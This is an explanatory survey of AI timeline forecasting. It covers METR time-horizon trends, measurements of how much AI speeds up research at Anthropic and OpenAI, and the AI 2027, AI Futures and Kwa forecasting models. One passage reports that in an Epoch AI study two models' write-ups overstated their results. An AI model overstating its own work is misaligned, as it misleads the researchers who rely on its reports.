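METR's tasks are cleaner than the work in most jobs. The instructions are complete, nobody else is involved, and a program checks the result. METR reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years if horizons there also double every 3.6 months.

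For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may not be a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

METR tested models' judgement directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for such work because a developer may wait months to learn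 whether a research direction was a good choice.

Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. A result of zero useful evaluations also doesn't show how close the models came, and many benchmarks stayed near zero before scores rose quickly. METR's results so far are consistent with both short and long timelines. Forecasters with short timelines expect skill on checkable tasks to carry over to judgement, or expect developers to find ways to train judgement too. Those with longer timelines think judgement will hold AI back well after it can write almost any program.

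Some evidence from real workplaces is less favourable to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons implied by models' scores on Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from the index rather than from METR's direct measurements. METR also times newcomers, so part of the gap may come from company staff needing less time for the same work. But the direction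 of the gap agrees with what METR found on messy tasks.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If real-world horizons keep doubling more slowly, later milestones will be delayed by more, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

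### Which horizon would count as AGI

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not give a date for AGI, because nobody has established which horizon corresponds to it. It could arguably be a work-month, since people organise much of their work into projects of about that length, or several years, since some research takes that long. Each tenfold increase in the required horizon adds 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the current rate and nearly two years at the old one.

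The required reliability also matters. An employer would not rely on an assistant who fails half the time unless the failures were easy to spot and the work easy to repeat. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, models can complete tasks of a given length at 80% reliability about nine months after they can at 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar but has not measured it.

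### What happens if compute growth slows

The trend in horizons may depend on the growth of compute, which probably can't continue at its present rate far into the 2030s. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown would matter. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, which also takes compute. If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by γ%, then

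horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant *k* times the growth rate of experimental compute. So if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at γ(1 + *k*) times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share training methods. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive.

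OpenAI's own projections of its spending imply that the growth of compute will slow from about 2028. A forecast using these projections puts a month-long time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

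The study started from the seven-month doubling time, about twice the current 3.6 months. At the current rate, horizons would grow from 27 hours to a work-month in late summer 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The 2033 estimate is therefore out of date, but a slowdown could still delay longer horizons. If the growth rate halved at the end of 2027, horizons would reach a work-year in mid-2029 instead of autumn 2028.

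Recent progress also casts some doubt on the fixed link between compute and horizons. Horizons have grown much faster since 2024, while training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. Experimental compute may have grown faster, which would fit the model. Otherwise something besides compute has been driving the trend, and a shortage of chips might slow it less than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do enough research to make up for slower growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would hold only until that happened.

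## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research, so each generation of models may help the next arrive sooner. If that happens, a trend fitted to earlier years gives dates that are too late. Suppose a measure of ability rises by one point in one year and two points in the next. A straight line through both years rises by 1.5 points a year, a quarter less than the current pace, and it falls further behind if the pace keeps increasing. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months.

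Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of counting AI's help twice. METR's 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons comes from models that AI helped to build. Extrapolating that trend already includes the speed-up so far, so forecasters should add only the further speed-up they expect.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

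The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

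The interval understates the uncertainty because, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion, and the team said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

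Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a recovery.

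Including unreleased models makes a lasting speed-up more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old rate. The internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who follow only public releases could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

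Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself writes. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

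The published evidence makes some acceleration likely but leaves its size very uncertain. The case for a figure close to two depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Anthropic's own estimate was not much lower. In August its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a twofold speedup that is plausibly caused by automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

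### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

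New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration that began in 2024 mainly to reasoning models. That explanation fits METR's comparison less well, because the comparison period starts in March 2024 and already includes much of the gain from reasoning. Later improvements in reinforcement learning could still have contributed.

Another candidate is compute for experiments, as distinct from compute for training the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

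*L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *E* is experimental compute. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company has good reason to give them *K* times as much compute to test their ideas. Progress then becomes *K* times as fast, and AI deserves 55% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives 44% to AI and 36% to experimental compute, according to the summary in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026). The other 20% remains unexplained.

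The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more experimental compute at a constant cost. In practice, the company would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute to experiments, but this would explain the difference only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

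Part of this dispute is about what counts as a cause, since Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for forecasts because, if faster research requires matching growth in experimental compute, progress will slow when the company can't get enough chips, however good its models are.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

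The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

She begins by splitting the growth of effective compute into its two parts. Let *c* be the yearly growth of training compute and *a* that of algorithmic efficiency, both in orders of magnitude. If AI makes overall progress *s* times as fast while *c* stays the same, algorithmic progress must become

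*s* + (*s* − 1) × *c*/*a*

times as fast. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, *c*/*a* is about 0.9, and doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to go 2.9 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3. She widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up and its size is uncertain.

Cotra next asks how much labour this takes. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster speeds up progress less than proportionally. She assumes that labour (*L*) and experimental compute (*E*) matter equally and that progress is proportional to √(*LE*). If experimental compute only grows as it did before, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

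Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has moved faster for several months has used up the easier ideas and is working on problems it would otherwise have reached later, with more staff and chips. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about tenfold today, though she calls it very uncertain. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is worth more than ten times as many staff because large teams waste effort on coordination.

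The inference greatly magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, with the growth rates above and AI as the only cause:

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as much |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
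| 2.9 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration in the main estimate, the labour needed falls from 7.3 times to 5.6 times. The calculation also assumes that index scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute. This assumption is harder to check because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The assumption about experimental compute matters even more. If Anthropic increased it as much as Tadepalli expects, labour and compute rose together, and the main estimate requires only 2.7 times as much labour. Cotra's 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27 if labour counts for a third of research effort instead of half, and about 3.5 to 7.4 with Greenblatt's 55%. If ideas have not become noticeably harder to find in the past year, the final increase to ten is unnecessary.

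Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

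People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The growth in self-reports may be more informative than their level. A post quoted in wunan's forum thread says that Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 in late 2025. Its author suspected these figures were inflated. If staff exaggerate by a similar factor each time, uplift has still grown severalfold, although the two groups may not be comparable.

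### Code output

Another indication is how much code Anthropic produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Infobae reported that an October securities filing by the company put daily code contributions per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses the eightfold figure to test whether work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and planning. If coding took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means they now produce far more code for each hour of thought, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have had to choose between.

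But the extra code may not be worth much. A commenter on Kwa's post said that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Code output is good evidence that engineers work differently, but forecasters can't convert it into a rate of research progress unless they know how much people learned from the additional experiments.

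### Experiments and task-level evidence

Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. In data that METR (2026) reported in February, AI made software developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, depending on the group. METR randomly decided which tasks developers could use AI for, which avoids the problem of self-assessment. But developers who relied heavily on AI were reluctant to take part, or held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many cases in which AI helped most, so its estimates are probably too low.

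Companies' records of delegated work show rapid change since then. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models, and people still supervised the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so these rates do not apply to all research.

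An agent with a 46% success rate can save less time than expected, because researchers must explain tasks, check results and redo failed work. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour explaining a three-hour task and checking the result, and has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. The expected time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. The speedup is 2.7 times with a success rate of 79%, and only 1.1 times with 25%. The saving is larger if failed attempts are partly useful, or if the agent does work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

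Models look weakest at producing important research results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent one.

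*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar weakness. Agents were given two research questions that human researchers had answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the outcome fits what METR learned at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

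### How the results fit together

AI can make researchers much faster even if it cannot invent a good training method itself. Researchers can choose the ideas and have AI write the code, run the experiments and watch for errors. Tests of invention require models to choose the ideas, which is what they do worst. Poor results on those tests are therefore evidence against full automation today, but only weak evidence against AI doubling the pace of progress under human direction.

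The studies also cover different people, tools and dates. METR reported the results of its developer experiment when Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work. Six months later, that share had reached 26%. Anthropic's staff can use unreleased models, and the median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A developer outside these companies with an ordinary subscription gets much less help.

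Even with the twelvefold speed-up that staff report, overall progress might be only about 2.3 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, twelve times the labour makes algorithmic progress √12, or about 3.5, times as fast, but training compute grows no faster than before.

A tenfold labour uplift is harder to reconcile with the records of delegated work. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and nothing else changed. Researchers would do the same mix of work only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To be ten times as fast, they would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. Claude's share has probably risen since August, and researchers may gain more than this calculation shows by changing what they do. But the task-level evidence fits a twofold or threefold uplift more easily than a tenfold one. If experimental compute grew along with labour, the smaller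 uplift would be enough to explain METR's main estimate.

### Whether the speed-up will continue

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a single doubling does not show that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

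Davidson now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed, since a moderate rise in ability brought a large increase in useful labour. He has changed his mind less about whether labour alone can keep increasing research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) called a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to runaway progress. Davidson thinks that a doubling without such a shortage rules out the most pessimistic versions of that objection, but that compute could still become the limit somewhat later. Algorithmic progress that depends on scale might also slow if training runs stopped growing.

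He adds that people who doubt AI's role cannot dismiss the result. If extra labour did not speed up progress, a given amount of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the last link in the loop. Tadepalli's argument gives sceptics another explanation, because Anthropic may have increased both labour and experimental compute. In that case, the past year is weak evidence of how fast research would go if AI kept improving but the supply of chips did not grow.

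*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. Tadepalli accepts the finding about experimental compute but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to keep buying more. If that explanation is right, the supply of chips is the thing to watch.

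## Models that combine the trends, from AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

Compute, algorithms, time horizons and AI's help with research affect one another, so a forecast based on only one of them leaves out these interactions. Some forecasters therefore combine them in one simulation. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed models of this kind and revised them several times since April 2025.

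### The forecast behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

One of their two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the best public model's horizon at 80% reliability in March 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half on METR's tasks. Lifland said ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, because those tasks are easier than real work of the same length. Both gave 40% to 45% to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The choice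 of curve makes a large difference:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months (end of 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months (spring 2031) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

The two forecasters added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. They then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. Both got a median of 2027.

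Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap between RE-Bench and the real job. The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own estimates.

| Gap to close | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
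|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for what the models left out, the three forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch differed most on work without outside feedback. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, it pointed out that even a well-defined project involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among many agents and putting the results back together. It also warned that forecasters who work within a model find it hard to consider every factor.

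*Comments on AI 2027* objects that lists of gaps have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but accepts the warning, since people once thought that playing chess would require general intelligence. The forecasters allow for this problem in the "anything else" row, where FutureSearch's estimate is nearly five times as large as Jurkovic's.

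### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast after reading its code. The critique focused mainly on the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, so infinitely many fit into 45 months (4.5/0.1), and the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value. The forecast therefore draws little information from how capable AI is today. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a difference of 36 doublings, would delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months, from 37 months to 45.

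The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the forecasters gave it no uncertainty range and little justification. One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that if this is true, progress has been slower than it appears from release dates.

Titotal also compared the model with the past by running it backwards. The median superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier measurements. The estimated effect of AI on research fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools were slowing researchers down at the time. The authors later found an error in their code that explains this. They meant only the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway from a speed-up of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.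 The error moved the model's median by about nine months.

Two other findings concerned presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The team also shared a graph on social media as AI 2027's prediction, but the graph did not come from the model and made each doubling 15% quicker instead of 10%.

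Titotal argued more broadly that METR had only 11 data points, and many curves fit them. Two curves with three parameters each fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one implied an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They withdrew the argument about release dates, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, and said it might be better to drop RE-Bench. Lifland's revised model, dated May 2025, gave the 10% figure a range and raised the medians of both methods by two years, to 2029 and 2030. Lifland maintained that nobody can forecast AGI from simple extrapolation alone. In December the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

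They kept the idea that horizons accelerate. If AI can eventually match people at work of any length, given proportionally more time for longer work, its horizon has no upper limit. But that does not justify how fast the curve rises. With the original medians, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could improve a model that much in so little time, since the simulation already counted AI's help with research separately.

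The critique shows that the simulation mostly turned its authors' judgements into dates and added little evidence to them. It does not show that superhuman coders are far off. Titotal's plain exponential through the 2024–2025 measurements reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Users enter forecasts of human labour and of compute for training and experiments. From these the model calculates how fast algorithms improve, and the resulting effective compute determines what AI can do. The model divides progress into three stages.

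**Automating coding.** As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%, because a curve that levelled off at 100% would never reach it, and people would always remain better at some essential task. The original model placed the Automated Coder (AC) on this curve according to the time horizon it would need. Experiments also need compute, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a limited factor. The forecasters' 90% range for that factor was about twofold to 200-fold.

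**Automating research taste.** A researcher with better taste makes more progress from the same experiments. In August 2026 Lifland estimated that a top researcher's taste is worth four times a median researcher's. AI's taste improves with effective compute. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it can do all the coding and its taste matches that of the best human team.

**Feedback.** Better taste improves algorithms faster, which produces models with better taste still. Meanwhile the remaining ideas get harder to find. Let *S* be software efficiency and *R* the amount of research. A standard equation for this is

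growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β,

where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If better software raises research in proportion to *S*^γ, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(γ − β). With γ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last, and progress runs away until something else limits it. With γ = 0.4, each doubling takes 15% longer, and the explosion fizzles out unless compute keeps growing. A modest disagreement about how fast taste improves can therefore decide whether superintelligence follows SAR within months. Kokotajlo's estimate of that rate in August was about 30% higher than Lifland's.

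The August version also accounted for the fact that a company must train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 METR published an eight-parameter model by its researcher Thomas Kwa. Kwa had found that one parameter of the larger model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could by itself move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. If AC is 12 doublings away and the first takes five months, AC arrives in five years if every doubling takes the same time. It arrives in three years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in nine if each takes 10% more. The data so far are consistent with all three.

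Kwa therefore left out time horizons and modelled the share *f* of AI research work that AI can do:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1/(1 + (*E*/(*CS*))^*v*)

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *S* is software efficiency, so *CS* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. Labour is divided by 1 − *f* because people do only the tasks that AI cannot. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

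We can roughly check the result by hand. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, that efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Together, the two growth rates multiply effective compute by 13 a year. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, effective compute must rise about two-million-fold for *f* to go from 37.5% to 99%. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model, which also includes slower compute growth after 2029 and AI's help with research, gives a median of 2032.

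The speed of automation matters most. Across Kwa's range for *v*, the same calculation gives dates from the start of 2029 to mid-2034. The rate of algorithmic progress matters less, though researchers disagree widely about it. Lowering it from fivefold to threefold a year moves the central date only to early 2033.

Kwa made several cautious assumptions. AI never does quite all the work, and the tasks it can't do are strict bottlenecks, so even if AI did 90% of tasks instantly, work would be only ten times as fast. The AI Futures Model and Davidson's model treat bottlenecks less strictly. With the AI Futures Model's setting, the standard formula gives a speed-up of about 32 in the same case. Even with Kwa's cautious assumptions, most of the simulations had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before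 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

That conclusion is not fully independent of other forecasts, because Kwa took some of the inputs from other timelines models and from asking around. Kwa also couldn't test the model on earlier years, since AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. But the model does show that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require assuming accelerating time horizons or superhuman taste.

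### The uplift model

The AI Futures Project had similar doubts about time horizons. Its August 2026 update gave most weight to coding uplift, because forecasters can estimate the uplift at AC more confidently than the horizon. Its simplest version is the extrapolation of uplift minus 1 that gave May 2028 with Kokotajlo's medians: an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Changing one input at a time gives:

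| Input changed | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 2 months | 8 | spring 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | early 2029 |
| Uplift at AC 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
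| Uplift at AC 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

The values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's developer experiment. These speed-ups are nearly the same, but they give dates a year apart because the part above 1 has to grow, and 0.2 is five times 0.04. The value of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

The doubling time is also hard to estimate. Lifland and colleagues explain that uplift in the staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. If it had arrived when the trend predicted, the doubling time would be about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The 32 in the table is the full model's median uplift at AC. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because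 the model does not account for AI doing some coding less efficiently than people.

The full model uses today's uplift and its doubling time to set the curve for automating coding. The group added a version based on revenue. AI companies' revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder (AC) would earn and work back to the score required. For Kokotajlo, time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave almost the same date.

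Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his inputs.

### How the medians moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
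|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They cited METR's new set of tasks and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon that AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast for AC about six months closer.

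In August the two medians moved by about half a year each, and Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast, gave a median of January 2029. All three gave AC at least a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, but the dates by which they were 90% confident were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in it and shortages of data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo followed the model closely but moved its date one month earlier, because events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027, which would put AC in mid-2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated that speed at 65%.

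### The November 2026 update

Three months later, all the forecasters said that SAR, a harder milestone than AC, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

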